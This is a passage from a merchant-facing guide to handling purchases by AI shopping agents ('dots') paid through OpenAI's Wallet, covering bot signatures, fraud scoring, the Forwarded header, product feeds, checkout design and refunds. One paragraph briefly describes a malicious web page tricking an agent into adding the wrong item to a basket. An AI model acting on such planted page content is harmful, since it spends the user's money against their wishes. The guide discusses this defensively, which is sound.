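Companies began using Web Bot Auth well before it was close to a finished standard. Cloudflare proposed it on 15 May 2025 and began accepting signatures in its verified bots programme on 1 July. On 28 August, Cloudflare added a category for agents directed by end users. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* lists Browserbase and Anchor Browser, which supply browsers for AI agents, among the companies supporting the method. The IETF approved a working group in October 2025, but the group didn't adopt the protocol as a draft until 1 September 2026. Details may still change while it remains a draft, and the current version expires on 5 March 2027 unless updated.

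Rijo's September 2026 explainer lists Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore among the services that sign browser traffic, and Vercel, Shopify and Stytch among the companies that have added support. Meta started later. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports that Jérôme Segura of DataDome, a bot-management company, began noticing signatures on some of the Muse agent's requests around 12 October. By 30 October, he was still finding only "a relatively small number" and advised sites to keep using other detection methods.

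These reports don't give the share of agent traffic that is signed, and their broader figures count all automated visitors. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reported on 30 September that automated visitors made up more than half of the traffic reaching sites on its network, and that AI agents were the fastest-growing part. A shop that refused every unsigned bot would therefore lose some customers who use other companies' agents, even if it admitted every dot.

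### What a valid signature leaves unproved

A valid signature from chatgpt.com shows that the request came from a system holding OpenAI's key, but not who gave the instruction or whether that person is honest. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists the agent as verified but marks its access as "intermediary", which means that end users can control it. Requests from a hijacked ChatGPT account carry the same valid signature as the real owner's.

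The signature also doesn't show that the user wants this particular purchase. OpenAI signs requests while the dot is still browsing, long before the approval screen appears. If a malicious page tricks a dot into adding the wrong item to the basket, the requests that add it still carry valid signatures. The Wallet approval is meant to catch this kind of mistake, but the signature contains no record of that approval.

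Mastercard describes a further check, in which a shop or its CDN looks the agent up in a registry of agents that the card networks have vetted. According to Mastercard, a match confirms that the agent follows the networks' rules, and the shop's fraud protections stay active. The check doesn't identify the customer. Mastercard warns that, without a separate identity token, every agent visit looks like an anonymous session, so the shop can't apply a loyalty discount or recognise a regular buyer.

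This also makes abuse harder to deal with. If one person uses a dot to repeatedly reserve all the herb shop's stock, blocking OpenAI's signature would shut out every other dot customer. Cloudflare has begun to offer a Hashed User ID, a scrambled identifier that, Rijo reports, lets a site act against one user of a shared agent without affecting the others. A shop would need to confirm that this works for dots before relying on it. The playbook's own source of information about the user is the Forwarded header, which is meant for the shop's risk system rather than its firewall.

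## Getting fraud checks to recognise legitimate agent purchases

A verified signature lets a dot reach the herb shop's checkout. The shop's risk system then scores the order, but it has no record that the firewall verified the dot unless someone has connected the two systems. Without that record, it may treat a paying customer's dot as a thief's bot.

### How a risk system scores an order

A simple risk system adds or subtracts points using rules written by the shop or its supplier. Larger systems use a machine-learning model trained on past orders, including those that ended in a chargeback, where the card issuer reverses a payment after the customer disputes it.

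The shop decides how much risk to accept, and the sensible limit depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose the herb shop makes $20 on an order and would lose $60 in goods, postage and fees if the buyer were a thief. Accepting the order makes money on average while the chance of fraud is below 25%, because a 75% chance of gaining $20 balances a 25% chance of losing $60. A shop that makes $40 on a laptop and stands to lose $880 breaks even at about 4%. Most shops set their limit well below the break-even point because card networks penalise shops with too many chargebacks. An electronics shop is therefore more likely than a herb shop to reject an order over a single odd signal.

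### Signals that mislead when a dot places the order

The IP address usually shows who runs the visitor's network and roughly where the visitor is. A home connection near the billing address is reassuring, while a connection from a data centre is a warning sign, because fraudsters often rent servers. A dot's IP address belongs to a data centre no matter who the customer is.

Device details are just as unhelpful. A script on the checkout page collects details such as the browser version, screen size and fonts, and combines them into a fingerprint that can identify a returning device. Dots probably run on very similar cloud computers, so many customers could share one fingerprint. If each customer also pays with a new token, their purchases look to the risk system like one device using dozens of cards, the same pattern a thief creates when testing stolen card numbers.

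Risk systems also track how visitors type and browse. Thieves often paste in card numbers, while cardholders type their own and make mistakes. Some behaviour that is normal for a dot would be odd for a person. A dot may sit idle for several minutes while the user approves the purchase, then fill in the whole form in a second or two.

Card history is unreliable too, because a regular customer's token may look like a new card.

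The address match is more dependable. The issuer compares the order's billing address with the one it has on file and returns the result with its response to the charge. This still works when a dot places the order, provided the dot enters the right billing address. If a dot copied a gift recipient's address into the billing fields, the addresses would not match.

Other evidence doesn't depend on the browser. The customer's email address, phone number, past deliveries and choice of goods mean the same thing whether a person or a dot fills in the form. Thieves prefer things they can resell, such as gift cards and phones, to a $59.97 set of herbs.

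### The Forwarded header

According to Park, the playbook's remedy is for businesses to check that their risk systems read the user signals in the Forwarded header. This header lets an intermediary pass on information about the party it acts for. The IETF standardised it in 2014 as RFC 7239, mainly for proxies, which are servers that relay other people's web requests. A dot hides the customer's connection in much the same way, though it isn't a conventional proxy.

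A simple example looks like this:

`Forwarded: for=203.0.113.7;proto=https`

The `for` parameter identifies the party that made the request, and `proto` records whether the original connection used HTTP or HTTPS. The standard's other two parameters are `host`, the domain the visitor asked for, and `by`, the intermediary that received the request. Semicolons separate parameters. When a request passes through several intermediaries, each can add an entry after a comma.

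The value of `for` can be an IP address, the word "unknown", or an invented identifier that starts with an underscore, such as `_k29x`, which can distinguish users without revealing where they are. The standard also allows extra parameters.

The most useful signal OpenAI could send is the user's own IP address, because the risk system could compare its location with the billing address. But a shop shouldn't build its checks on the assumption that it will receive one. A location lookup can use an IP address such as `203.0.113.7` but not an identifier such as `_k29x`, so developers should take the fields from the live playbook and compare them with the header on a real dot's request. Even a genuine address may give an imprecise location, because a phone on a mobile network can appear to be in another city.

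#### Why the header needs a verified sender

Anyone can write a Forwarded header. If the herb shop trusted every one it received, it would make fraud easier, because a thief with a stolen card could send orders from a rented server and make them appear to come from a home on the cardholder's street. The shop should use the header only on requests with a valid signature from chatgpt.com, except for entries added by its own CDN, which it can use on any request.

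A valid signature may not cover the Forwarded header. The one Castle recorded in 2025 didn't. If dots still sign the same parts, someone who copied a signed request could change the Forwarded value without invalidating the signature. Developers should check whether Signature-Input lists `forwarded`. If it doesn't, the header is still useful evidence, but the signature doesn't authenticate it.

The CDN can complicate this by adding an entry of its own:

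`Forwarded: for=203.0.113.7, for=198.51.100.20`

Here the first address is the customer's and the second is the dot's. A system that reads only the last entry will again score the data centre's address instead of the customer's. If the signature covers the header, the CDN has to check the signature before adding anything to the header, because the addition changes the signed text.

#### Getting the signals to the risk system

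Scripts on a web page can't read the headers of the request that loaded the page, so a fraud supplier that relies on its own checkout script may never receive the Forwarded value. The shop's server does receive it, and has to include it in the order data sent to the supplier, along with a note that the CDN verified the agent.

Many servers take the visitor's address from X-Forwarded-For, an older header with a similar name, and ignore Forwarded, so developers should check which one their code reads. They should also send the customer's address and the dot's address in separate fields, since investigators may need both.

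OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* also lists a field called `risk_signals` among the data for a delegated payment under the earlier Agentic Commerce Protocol. A dot pays through the shop's web form instead, so code that relies on `risk_signals` won't help with Wallet orders.

### An illustrative order, scored three ways

The scores below are invented, and real systems use far more signals. Suppose the herb shop accepts orders that score up to 20, sends those from 21 to 60 to a person for review, and rejects anything higher. The shop calculates the score after the issuer responds, so it already has the result of the address match. The customer is sending the $66.30 herb set to a friend.

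| Signal | Unknown visitor | Verified agent, no user signals | Verified agent with the user's address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection from a data centre | +25 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance from the billing address | +15 (far away) | +10 (unknown) | −5 (nearby) |
| Browser under software control | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| Form filled in unusually fast | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Card number new to the shop | +10 | +10 | +10 |
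| Delivery to someone else's address | +15 | +15 | +15 |
| Billing address matches | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| **Total** | **85: reject** | **25: review** | **10: accept** |

Most of the improvement comes from verifying the agent, which explains the data centre, the automated browser and the fast typing. The user's address makes a smaller difference, but here it keeps the order out of manual review. The new card number and the gift address count against the order in all three cases, because an agent's involvement doesn't explain them.

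The shop could instead accept every verified dot automatically, which would be simpler but would discard the last three signals, the ones that could still reveal a stolen card.

### What the fraud and payment firms offer

The seven firms OpenAI named as partners differ in what they have published about agent orders. AI Founders' *OpenAI vyřešilo platby agentů. O nákupu teď rozhoduje váš bot firewall* (2026), a Czech analysis of the launch, describes Stripe, Adyen and Riskified as payment providers that can approve agent orders. This overstates what a partnership with OpenAI guarantees, because Riskified scores orders rather than processing payments, and the issuer still decides whether to approve the charge.

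Riskified has a working product for agent orders. Pincovski (2026), in *Spreedly adds Riskified fraud checks for AI agent orders*, reported on 17 November that shops using Spreedly, which connects merchants to payment providers, can add Riskified's AI Agent Intelligence as a step before payment. It identifies orders from AI shopping agents and lets the shop write rules to approve them, decline them or ask for more verification, without changing payment providers. Running the check before payment is particularly useful for Wallet because a rejected order doesn't use up the token. A shop should still confirm that the product recognises dots and reads their Forwarded header, since the Spreedly announcement covers AI agents in general.

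The payment firms' published material is less directly useful for scoring a dot's order:

- **Adyen** surveyed more than 200 large merchants about what holds back agent shopping. AI Founders lists the obstacles as competing protocols, messy product data, old systems, unclear liability and the work of connecting merchants at scale. This is market research, not a fraud feature.
- **Checkout.com** has set out a position on who should run the checkout. Josef (2026), in *OpenAI’s agentic commerce shift*, argues on the company's site that AI should handle product discovery while merchants keep control of the checkout. Wallet fits that model, and a shop that runs its own checkout can keep its own fraud tools.
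- **Stripe** supplies single-use cards through its Link service, which AI Founders says some agents from Anthropic, Meta and xAI already use to pay. These cards help the buyer's agent, but they don't tell the shop how to score a dot.

OpenAI lists Forter, Sardine and Signifyd as cooperating firms, but their customers should ask what the cooperation covers. They should ask how the firm identifies a dot, whether it reads the Forwarded header, and whether the feature is already on or needs a new setting. If a firm can't show a dot's order in its dashboard, marked as an agent purchase, it probably doesn't have the feature working yet.

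Other suppliers are building similar checks. *Experian's checks on AI shopping agents gain DataDome behavior monitoring* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Experian has added DataDome's monitoring of agent behaviour to its own agent checks. The vendor claims to read each session in under two milliseconds, with no need to rebuild the checkout. At that speed, the check won't hold up a sale, but the figure doesn't measure how often the check is right.

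### Finding out where a decline came from

When a customer's dot reports a failed purchase, the customer can't tell who refused it, and the shop may not know at first either. The shop's payment records usually narrow down the possibilities.

| Who stopped the order | What the records show | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's risk system, before payment | An attempted order with no matching payment attempt | Find the rule or score that rejected it |
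| The payment provider | A blocked payment with a risk reason from the provider and no issuer response | Ask the provider which rule applied and whether the shop can change it |
| The card network or issuer | A payment attempt with a decline code | Look up the code and ask the provider about repeated refusals |
| The shop's risk system or staff, after payment | An approved payment that the shop later cancelled or refunded | Check the review queue and the rules for cancelling orders |

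Common decline codes include 51 for insufficient funds, 54 for an expired card and 59 for suspected fraud. Code 05 is a refusal with no reason given. Payment providers often replace these codes with their own wording, so the shop may have to open the full payment record to find the original code.

The card network can also affect the result before the issuer does. Quartz (2026) reported that Visa, for example, monitors agents' transactions for fraud under its partnership with OpenAI. A network might also refuse a token that has expired or a purchase that exceeds the token's limit, and the shop could easily mistake this for a refusal by the customer's bank.

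A shop can't overturn an issuer's decision. It can ask the customer to contact the bank and identify the charge by its amount and time, rather than by the card digits on the shop's record. If issuers decline purchases by dots much more often than similar orders from other customers, the shop should take examples to its payment provider, which can raise them with the network.

### When the issuer wants an extra check

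Issuers sometimes decline a payment because they want more proof of the cardholder's identity. 3-D Secure lets an issuer check that identity during an online payment. The payment provider sends the issuer details of the order and the browser. The issuer may accept those as enough, or it may ask the customer to enter a code from a text message or confirm the payment in the bank's app.

When a dot makes the purchase, the challenge opens in a cloud browser rather than on the customer's phone. Confirmation in the bank's app could still work if the dot keeps the page open until the customer responds. A texted code is harder because the customer would have to pass it to the dot. Banks tell customers never to share these codes, and a shop shouldn't encourage them to paste one into a chat.

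The fingerprint scan in ChatGPT may not satisfy a 3-D Secure check, because OpenAI collects that approval but the card issuer runs the check and decides what proof to accept. A shop that uses 3-D Secure should therefore test a Wallet order that triggers a challenge before assuming such orders will go through.

Challenges should be fairly uncommon for now because Wallet accepts only US-issued cards and US law doesn't require 3-D Secure, while European rules require strong authentication for many online payments. A US shop can still trigger challenges by requesting 3-D Secure for every order from a data centre, which would include every dot's order. It would do better to apply that rule only to unverified visitors and judge verified dots on the rest of their score.

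An issuer may also refuse the first attempt and ask the shop to send the payment again with 3-D Secure. If the security code is single-use, the second attempt could fail even after the customer passes the challenge.

### What the fraud figures measure

Few current figures measure how often agent orders fail or turn out to be fraudulent. Pincovski reports Spreedly's finding that daily payment declines for suspected fraud were 31% higher over the long Thanksgiving shopping weekend in 2025 than on a typical November day. That finding covers all orders, not just those from agents. Payment attempts also rose by 20%, so suspected-fraud declines per attempt rose by only about 9%.

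Other figures measure opinion. In Spreedly's survey of 2,000 US adults, 52% gave fear of fraud as their main reason for not letting AI shop for them. Riskified found that 16% of consumers were comfortable with an agent spending their money autonomously and that 54% believed AI increases fraud risk. Both companies sell services that benefit from such worries, and customers' fear of fraud doesn't show how much fraud occurs. Riskified's question about autonomous spending also doesn't apply well to Wallet, because users currently approve every purchase.

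Agent orders may still be too rare for a shop to measure their fraud rate reliably. AI Founders reports that DoorDash and Uber have recorded only hundreds of agent orders, compared with hundreds of millions of rides and deliveries. If a shop found three frauds in 300 agent orders, its measured rate would be 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 2.9%.

A shop can collect its own figures by marking every order that arrives with a valid OpenAI signature. It should count rejections by its own system, blocks by its payment provider and refusals by issuers separately, then compare them with those for other orders of similar value. Chargebacks take longer to count because cardholders often have about four months to dispute a payment, so a shop with none by December may still receive some for orders placed in November.

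These figures are incomplete because the shop never finds out whether the orders it rejected were good. If a machine-learning model rejects every agent order, its rejections produce no evidence that it is wrong. To get that evidence, the herb shop could accept some agent orders under $30 that the model would have rejected and see how many lead to chargebacks, since a mistake on an order that small costs little.

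### When a thief uses a trusted agent

A shop that tunes its checks to accept dots can accept a fraudulent order because it came through a genuine agent. AI Founders argues that payment risk is no longer a good reason to refuse agents, since Wallet uses tokens and a person approves every payment. This argument is persuasive for stolen card numbers, because the shop never holds the real number, but less so for stolen accounts, where the thief is the person who approves the payment.

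One way to commit fraud is to take over someone's ChatGPT account after they have added a card. A phone's fingerprint check confirms that the user can unlock that phone, but it doesn't compare the fingerprint with the bank's records. A thief with a stolen password could therefore still approve purchases from their own phone, depending on whether OpenAI lets a newly connected phone do so and what it checks first.

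A thief could also add a stolen card to their own account. The issuer's checks may stop this when the card is added. Chase, for example, requires approval in its app, which a thief with only the card number shouldn't be able to give. Other issuers may require less, and the shop doesn't find out which checks took place.

Riskified's *Who owns the risk when AI pays?* describes a similar danger under OpenAI's earlier protocol. In its invented example, a shopper asks ChatGPT for five pairs of vintage sneakers at about $100 each and checks out without leaving the chat. Three weeks later, the cardholder calls the bank. Riskified has an interest in the problem because it sells fraud protection, but shops do have less information when the buyer never visits their site. A dot does visit the site, so the shop's own checks can run, although much of what they record describes OpenAI's computer.

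The invented scores for the herb order show how much the user's signals can help. If a thief had taken over the account from 1,500 miles away, the distance would add 15 points instead of subtracting 5, raising the total from 10 to 30 and sending the order to a person for review. If the thief lived near the cardholder, or used a hijacked home connection nearby, the score would stay at 10 and the shop would send the herbs.

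Shops can limit the damage by treating a valid signature as one piece of evidence and keeping stricter rules for the goods that thieves want most. The herb shop might automatically accept a verified dot's order for a plant but review an order for $500 in gift cards. It should also review an order again if the customer asks to change the delivery address after paying, because the user approved the original address and a thief may be trying to redirect the parcel.

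## Product data and checkout pages that an agent can use

A dot that gets past the herb shop's firewall still has to find the right product and fill in the checkout form. The playbook helps it find products through business profiles and product feeds, but seems to require much less for forms. Park and the other launch accounts mention no instructions for page design, so a shop that wants advice on its forms has to get it elsewhere, mainly from Mastercard.

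### Claiming a profile in Business Hub

ChatGPT may already show a profile of the herb shop based on public listings. If an old listing has the wrong opening hours, ChatGPT can repeat the mistake to customers. Business Hub, which is free during its beta, lets the owner claim the profile and correct it. *How to claim your business in ChatGPT* (Komando, 2026) lists hours and contact details among the details owners can correct. *How Crypto Companies Can Claim a ChatGPT Business Profile* (Stone, 2026) adds the business's name, category, services and website.

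Stone writes for crypto companies, but the steps come largely from OpenAI's help centre and apply to other businesses too:

1. The owner signs in to ChatGPT with an account the business controls, because that account becomes the profile's administrator.
2. They search for the business in Business Hub and select its listing, or add the business if it has none.
3. They prove the business is theirs with a code sent to its phone or email, a connection to its Shopify account, or a line of text added to its website's domain settings.
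4. OpenAI reviews the claim and emails the result.
5. Persona, an identity-verification company, checks the owner's government ID and may ask for business registration papers.
6. The owner corrects the details and publishes them.

For now, only stores and restaurants can claim an existing US listing, so a herb shop that sells only online would add itself through its website. The domain check often fails because many domain dashboards add the site's name automatically, so an owner who pastes in the full name ends up with a doubled address.

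Business Hub is open to eligible businesses wherever ChatGPT is available, according to Dynamic Business' *OpenAI just made it free to claim your business a profile*. Companies that already advertise with OpenAI or use its Enterprise plan claim their profiles through their OpenAI representative instead. Stone warns owners to expect fake verification emails, which are especially dangerous because the real process asks for a photo of an ID. Typing chatgpt.com, rather than following a link, is the safest way to open Business Hub.

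Dynamic Business also suggests correcting the shop's Google and Bing listings, which it describes as important sources for ChatGPT. It links to marketing guides for this advice rather than to OpenAI, but consistent listings take little effort and also help with ordinary search.

Business Hub also shows how often ChatGPT mentioned the business and how many people clicked through to its website over the past 28 days. Stone explains that a mention of an online shop counts only if ChatGPT cites the shop's website. Neither figure includes orders, so a shop still has to identify Wallet purchases by the signatures on the dot's requests.

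### Uploading a product feed

A product feed is a file with one row for each item a customer can buy. ChatGPT can use it, along with other retail sources and public web pages, when someone looks for a product. OpenAI's *Submit product feeds* separates the feed from a dot's visit to the shop. The feed doesn't change what is in a basket or confirm a purchase, and the shop's live website still determines the current price and stock.

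Once Persona has verified the owner, they can open the products section of Business Hub, choose the countries and currencies they sell in, and send the file in one of three ways:

- **Manual upload** suits a shop with a few products whose prices rarely change.
- **A hosted URL** is a web address where the shop keeps its latest file for OpenAI to collect.
- **SFTP**, a secure way of transferring files, lets the shop's software send each new version automatically.

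Shopify merchants may not need to upload anything. Dynamic Business reports that eligible Shopify products appear in ChatGPT through an existing connection, and that merchants can link a store to their profile from Business Hub or Shopify's settings.

Manic (2026) says in *Agentic Commerce For Small Merchants* that clean product data is 90% of the work small merchants need to do for agent shopping this year. The rest is "three admin clicks and a schema audit". A schema audit checks the product labels that a site's code gives to search engines and other software. Manic wrote this in June, five months before Wallet. A shop with tidy data and an awkward checkout could still lose a Wallet order.

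### The fields in a feed

OpenAI's *Feed Reference* requires nine basic fields and two for location.

| Required field | What it contains | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| `item_id` | A permanent ID for this exact item or variant | Never give an old ID to a different product |
| `title` | The product's name, ideally no more than 150 characters | Include the variant, such as its colour or size |
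| `description` | Plain factual text, ideally no more than 5,000 characters | Describe this item rather than the whole range |
| `url` | The product's page | Link to the page with the right variant already selected |
| `image_url` | The main picture | Show the variant in this row |
| `brand` and `seller_name` | The maker and the shop | Use real names, not placeholders |
| `price` | The regular price, such as `59.97 USD` | Include the currency and leave out thousands separators |
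| `availability` | In stock, out of stock, pre-order, backorder or unknown | A blank or misspelled value makes OpenAI reject the row |
| `target_countries` and `store_country` | Two-letter country codes | These don't switch the feed to another market |

Standard uploads target the US, whatever country codes the file contains. Business Hub asks sellers to choose their countries and currencies, which may lead a Canadian shop to think its feed will work in Canada. The shop should confirm this with OpenAI first.

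Optional fields cover details such as delivery and returns. A blank delivery price means the price is unknown, so a shop with free delivery should enter zero in US dollars if its type of feed supports the field. Three fields record whether the shop accepts returns, how many days customers have to make them, and where to find the policy. Linking to the policy doesn't fill in the other two fields. A shop should mark the rows for final-sale items as not accepting returns.

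A feed can also carry a GTIN, the number under a product's barcode. Its last digit catches typing errors. A shop can check it by multiplying the other digits by 3 and 1 in turn, from right to left, and adding the results. The last digit should bring the total to a multiple of 10. In OpenAI's example, 09506000134352, the first 13 digits give a total of 78, so the last digit has to be 2. A shop that doesn't have a GTIN for a product should leave the field out rather than invent one.

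By default, products in the feed are eligible for ChatGPT's search results, but the checkout setting is off. A shop can leave it off and still receive Wallet orders. The setting is for a separate connection, in which ChatGPT starts a purchase using the shop's plugin, and a dot doesn't use these plugins to pay with Wallet. According to OpenAI's *Product checkout conversion spec*, the plugins were in beta with approved partners in July 2026.

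### Which of the July 2026 rules still apply

Shops that prepared for the earlier protocol may have read OpenAI's July 2026 documentation, some of which is now out of date.

| July 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Only approved partners could submit feeds | The instructions require a claimed profile and an identity check, with no mention of partner approval |
| OpenAI generally recommended a full file once a day, with updates through an API (a direct connection between computer systems) | Shops send full files by manual upload, hosted URL or SFTP, and the instructions don't offer an API |
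| Shops could send promotions only through the API | The file has a field for the current sale price, but none for offers such as discount codes |
| OpenAI banned certain products from feeds | The feed instructions don't repeat or replace the list, so shops should assume it still applies |

The rule limiting feeds to approved partners probably ended around the launch of Business Hub on 10 November. It was still in force on 8 September, when Adi described it in *OpenAI Agentic Commerce Protocol*.

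Even approved shops had trouble getting access to the API. In *How can merchants enable product feed API access?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a merchant with approval and SFTP credentials asks how to start sending updates during the day. The public documentation listed the API's endpoints but didn't explain how to get access. Until OpenAI clarifies this, a shop should plan to send complete files.

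Sending only the changed rows could cause problems. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Overview* of file uploads describes each file as a full catalogue that OpenAI treats as the source of truth. If the herb shop uploaded a file containing only its three sale items, OpenAI might assume the shop's other products were gone.

The July list of banned products includes:

- adult content
- alcohol, nicotine, gambling and other age-restricted products
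- weapons and dangerous materials
- prescription-only medicines
- unlicensed financial products

OpenAI could remove a product from ChatGPT or ban its seller from appearing there. The list was written for feeds, and it is unclear whether a dot would refuse to buy wine directly from a merchant's website.

### A herb set with two variants

Suppose the herb shop sells its gift set in clay pots or glazed pots. The feed needs a row for each, with the same `group_id` in both rows so that ChatGPT can group them as versions of one product.

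| Field | Clay pots | Glazed pots |
|---|---|---|
| `item_id` | `HERB-CLAY` | `HERB-GLAZED` |
| `group_id` | `HERB` | `HERB` |
| `listing_has_variations` | `true` | `true` |
| `variant_dict` | `{"pot":"Clay"}` | `{"pot":"Glazed"}` |
| `title` | Herb gift set, clay pots | Herb gift set, glazed pots |
| `url` | `https://example.com/herbs?pot=clay` | `https://example.com/herbs?pot=glazed` |
| `price` | `59.97 USD` | `69.97 USD` |
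| `availability` | `in_stock` | `in_stock` |

The shop uploads this file at 2 a.m. At 9 a.m. it raises the price of the clay set to $64.97, and at 11 a.m. it sells the last glazed set. When a customer asks a dot for a gift at noon, ChatGPT may still have the old price and stock.

#### The old price

ChatGPT suggests the clay set at $59.97, but the dot finds it at $64.97 on the shop's website. The approval screen shows a total based on the new price. The customer may be annoyed and refuse, but they don't have to approve twice, because they hadn't yet approved the old price.

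The customer has to approve the purchase a second time if the price rises while the dot is waiting for their fingerprint. The same can happen if the product page shows an old saved price and the checkout applies the new one only at the last step. The shop can avoid both by honouring the price in an open basket for, say, 30 minutes.

#### The old stock figure

If the customer chooses the glazed set, the dot should find it marked as sold out and can offer the clay set instead. This wastes a little time but no money. The problem is worse if the website's own stock count is also out of date. The customer then approves the purchase, the card issuer authorises the payment, and the shop has to cancel the order because it has nothing to send. An accurate feed can't prevent this, so the shop has to check its stock again just before it takes payment.

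#### The wrong variant

Some product links open the default variant no matter which one the customer wanted. If the link for the glazed set opens the clay set, the dot could put the wrong one in the basket. The customer might catch this on the approval screen, but not if the shop's basket calls both sets "Herb gift set". The basket and order summary should use the same full name as the feed.

### How often to update the feed

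If the shop uploads its feed once a day and changes a price at a random time, the feed will have the wrong price for an average of 12 hours. Uploading every four hours cuts the average to two hours. Processing adds to the delay. Highview Apps' *How to Upload a ChatGPT Product Feed From Shopify* reports that some feeds took several days to appear in OpenAI's advertising system, which is also in beta. Highview sells a tool for exporting feeds, and its experience with advertising may not apply to ordinary product search.

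The feed doesn't support scheduled changes, even if the file includes dates. A shop has to send the sale price when the sale begins and remove it when the sale ends.

Items in advertising feeds expire after two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Create campaigns from product feeds*, so if a shop uploads its file by hand and misses an update, its ads could stop. For this reason, OpenAI recommends a hosted URL or automated SFTP.

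Even a current feed doesn't fully control what customers see. TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery* reports that ChatGPT may shorten titles, add its own labels, such as "Budget-friendly", and show prices that lag behind the shop's updates. Customer service staff should know this, because some customers will ask for the price ChatGPT showed them.

### How agents read a web page

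Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce* describes three ways agents read a page. Some look at a screenshot. Some read the DOM, the browser's internal map of everything on the page. Others use the accessibility tree, a simplified version of that map that browsers provide for tools such as screen readers.

Each method can miss something the others would catch. An agent that looks at a picture of the page can recognise a shopping basket icon, but one that reads the accessibility tree may find only a button with no name. An agent that reads the DOM may find a button that a pop-up has covered. Mastercard recommends testing all three, which makes sense for Wallet because OpenAI could change how dots read pages without telling shops.

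Mastercard also wants the important parts of each page to work without JavaScript, the code that makes pages interactive. At checkout, these include every form field, the delivery choices, the order summary and the submit button. This would help simple agents that download a page without running its code, but it is less urgent for a dot, which uses a full browser. Many payment providers' card forms also need JavaScript, so a shop with limited time should fix its labels first.

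### Labelling the form

Every button and field needs a name that software can read. Many checkouts put grey hint text inside each box instead, and it disappears as soon as someone starts typing. A proper label stays in place and is tied to its field in the page's code:

`<label for="csc">Security code</label>`

`<input id="csc" autocomplete="cc-csc" required>`

The first line names the box. In the second, `autocomplete="cc-csc"` identifies it as the box for the card's security code, and `required` means it can't be left empty. `autocomplete` has similar values for the card number, expiry date and each line of an address. Browsers already use these values to fill in forms for people, so adding them also helps customers who shop without an agent.

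A box labelled "Expiry" might require 12/31, 12/2031 or two separate entries. The label should show the expected format, and ideally the form should accept all the common ones. The same applies to phone and card numbers, which can be typed with or without spaces.

The card fields are often the hardest to fix because many shops display a form that belongs to their payment provider. The shop can't edit its code, so if a field has no name, the developer has to report it to the provider or look for a newer version of the form.

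### Guest checkout, logins and one-time codes

A dot may arrive at the herb shop without being signed in to the customer's account. If the shop requires an account, the dot has to sign in or create one before it can reach the payment page. Guest checkout avoids this by asking only for what the order needs, such as an email address and a delivery address. Reports of the launch don't list guest checkout among the playbook's requests, but it is probably the most useful change a shop that requires accounts can make.

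Signing in is harder for a dot than for the customer. If the shop doesn't recognize the dot's computer, it may text or email a one-time code, which causes the same trouble as a bank's texted code. A passkey, which replaces a password with a secret stored on the customer's device, may not work from a cloud browser. Turning these protections off for everyone would expose accounts to thieves, so it is better to let the dot buy as a guest.

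Guest orders miss out on loyalty discounts, and Mastercard notes that the shop also can't show personal prices or tell which marketing campaign led to the sale. The shop can partly make up for this by including a link in the confirmation email that lets customers add the order to their account, or by offering an optional field for a loyalty number.

### Pop-ups, totals and errors

Pop-ups and chat windows shouldn't cover the buttons a customer needs to complete a purchase, because an agent may have trouble finding the unlabelled "×" that closes them. Mastercard also suggests keeping the product's name, price and purchase button visible without scrolling. The simplest approach is to remove everything optional from the checkout and give any remaining window, such as a cookie notice, a clearly named button.

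The total needs a plain label, since a checkout may show several amounts at once. If the herb shop's page displays $59.97, a crossed-out $74.97 and "$15 off your next order", a dot has to work out which figure the customer will pay. A line reading "Total to pay: $66.30", written as text rather than as part of an image, makes a mistake much less likely. Optional extras such as gift wrapping should start unticked, or the customer may be asked to approve something they never wanted.

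Error messages should explain what went wrong and what to do next. "Enter a five-digit ZIP code" beside the relevant box is far more useful to a dot than a red outline or "Something went wrong" at the top of the page. The form should also keep everything the dot has already entered, because re-entering information creates new chances for mistakes.

Errors after the dot has submitted a payment are more serious. If the page freezes, the dot can't tell whether the order went through, and trying again could buy a second herb set. The shop should give each checkout a unique reference and ignore repeat orders with the same reference. It should also show a confirmation page with an order number, which the dot can report to the customer.

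### What tests of agents have found

Jarboe (2026), in *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part*, reports that tests by QAwerk, a software-testing company, found that checkouts, product data and refunds weren't ready for agents working at machine speed. Jarboe also reports that AI shopping orders on Shopify had grown fifteenfold, so many purchases evidently succeed. QAwerk has a commercial interest in finding faults. Its tests also came before Wallet, so they don't show how well a dot handles a long approval or a payment token.

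Small faults matter because a purchase has many steps. If a checkout has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time, it will complete about 82% of purchases, assuming that steps fail independently and any mistake ends the attempt. At 99.5% per step, it would complete about 95%. In that improved checkout, one unlabelled field that an agent gets wrong one time in ten would lose more orders than all the other steps combined.

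A shop can find many of these faults without a Wallet subscription. A developer can print a page's accessibility tree with Playwright, a free tool for controlling browsers, and check it for unnamed buttons and fields. Mastercard's basic tests have an agent find a product, change the basket, complete a purchase and locate the returns policy. They also include deliberate problems, such as an invalid payment or an out-of-stock item, to see whether the agent can recover.

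The herb shop should repeat each test, because an agent may succeed once and fail the next time on the same page. After 18 successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The step where each failed attempt stopped is more useful than the overall rate, because if both failures happened at the delivery menu, the developer knows what to fix.

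## Refunds, disputes and liability after an agent purchase

After the dot pays, the herb shop owes the customer what it would owe after any other sale. According to Park's summary of OpenAI's Wallet terms, the shop is the seller and handles refunds and cancellations, while the card's issuer handles disputes over the charge. The shop is therefore the merchant of record, the business legally responsible for the sale, and can't send a customer with a cracked pot to OpenAI.

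OpenAI's *Terms & policies* describes the Wallet terms as governing use of the feature, so they bind users rather than shops. A shop's obligations come from consumer law and its contract with its payment provider, which requires the shop to follow the card networks' rules.

OpenAI's separate Service Terms make users liable for the transactions their dots make and require them to give clear instructions, set limits and monitor what the dots do, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. These terms could make it harder for a user to get OpenAI to pay for a dot's mistake. They don't stop the user from disputing the charge, because the issuer decides disputes under network rules and US law.

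### Refunding a token

Staff should issue the $66.30 refund from the original order. The payment provider sends the refund to the card network with a reference to the original charge. The network looks up the real card behind the token, as it did for the payment, so the shop doesn't need the card number. The issuer then credits the customer's account.

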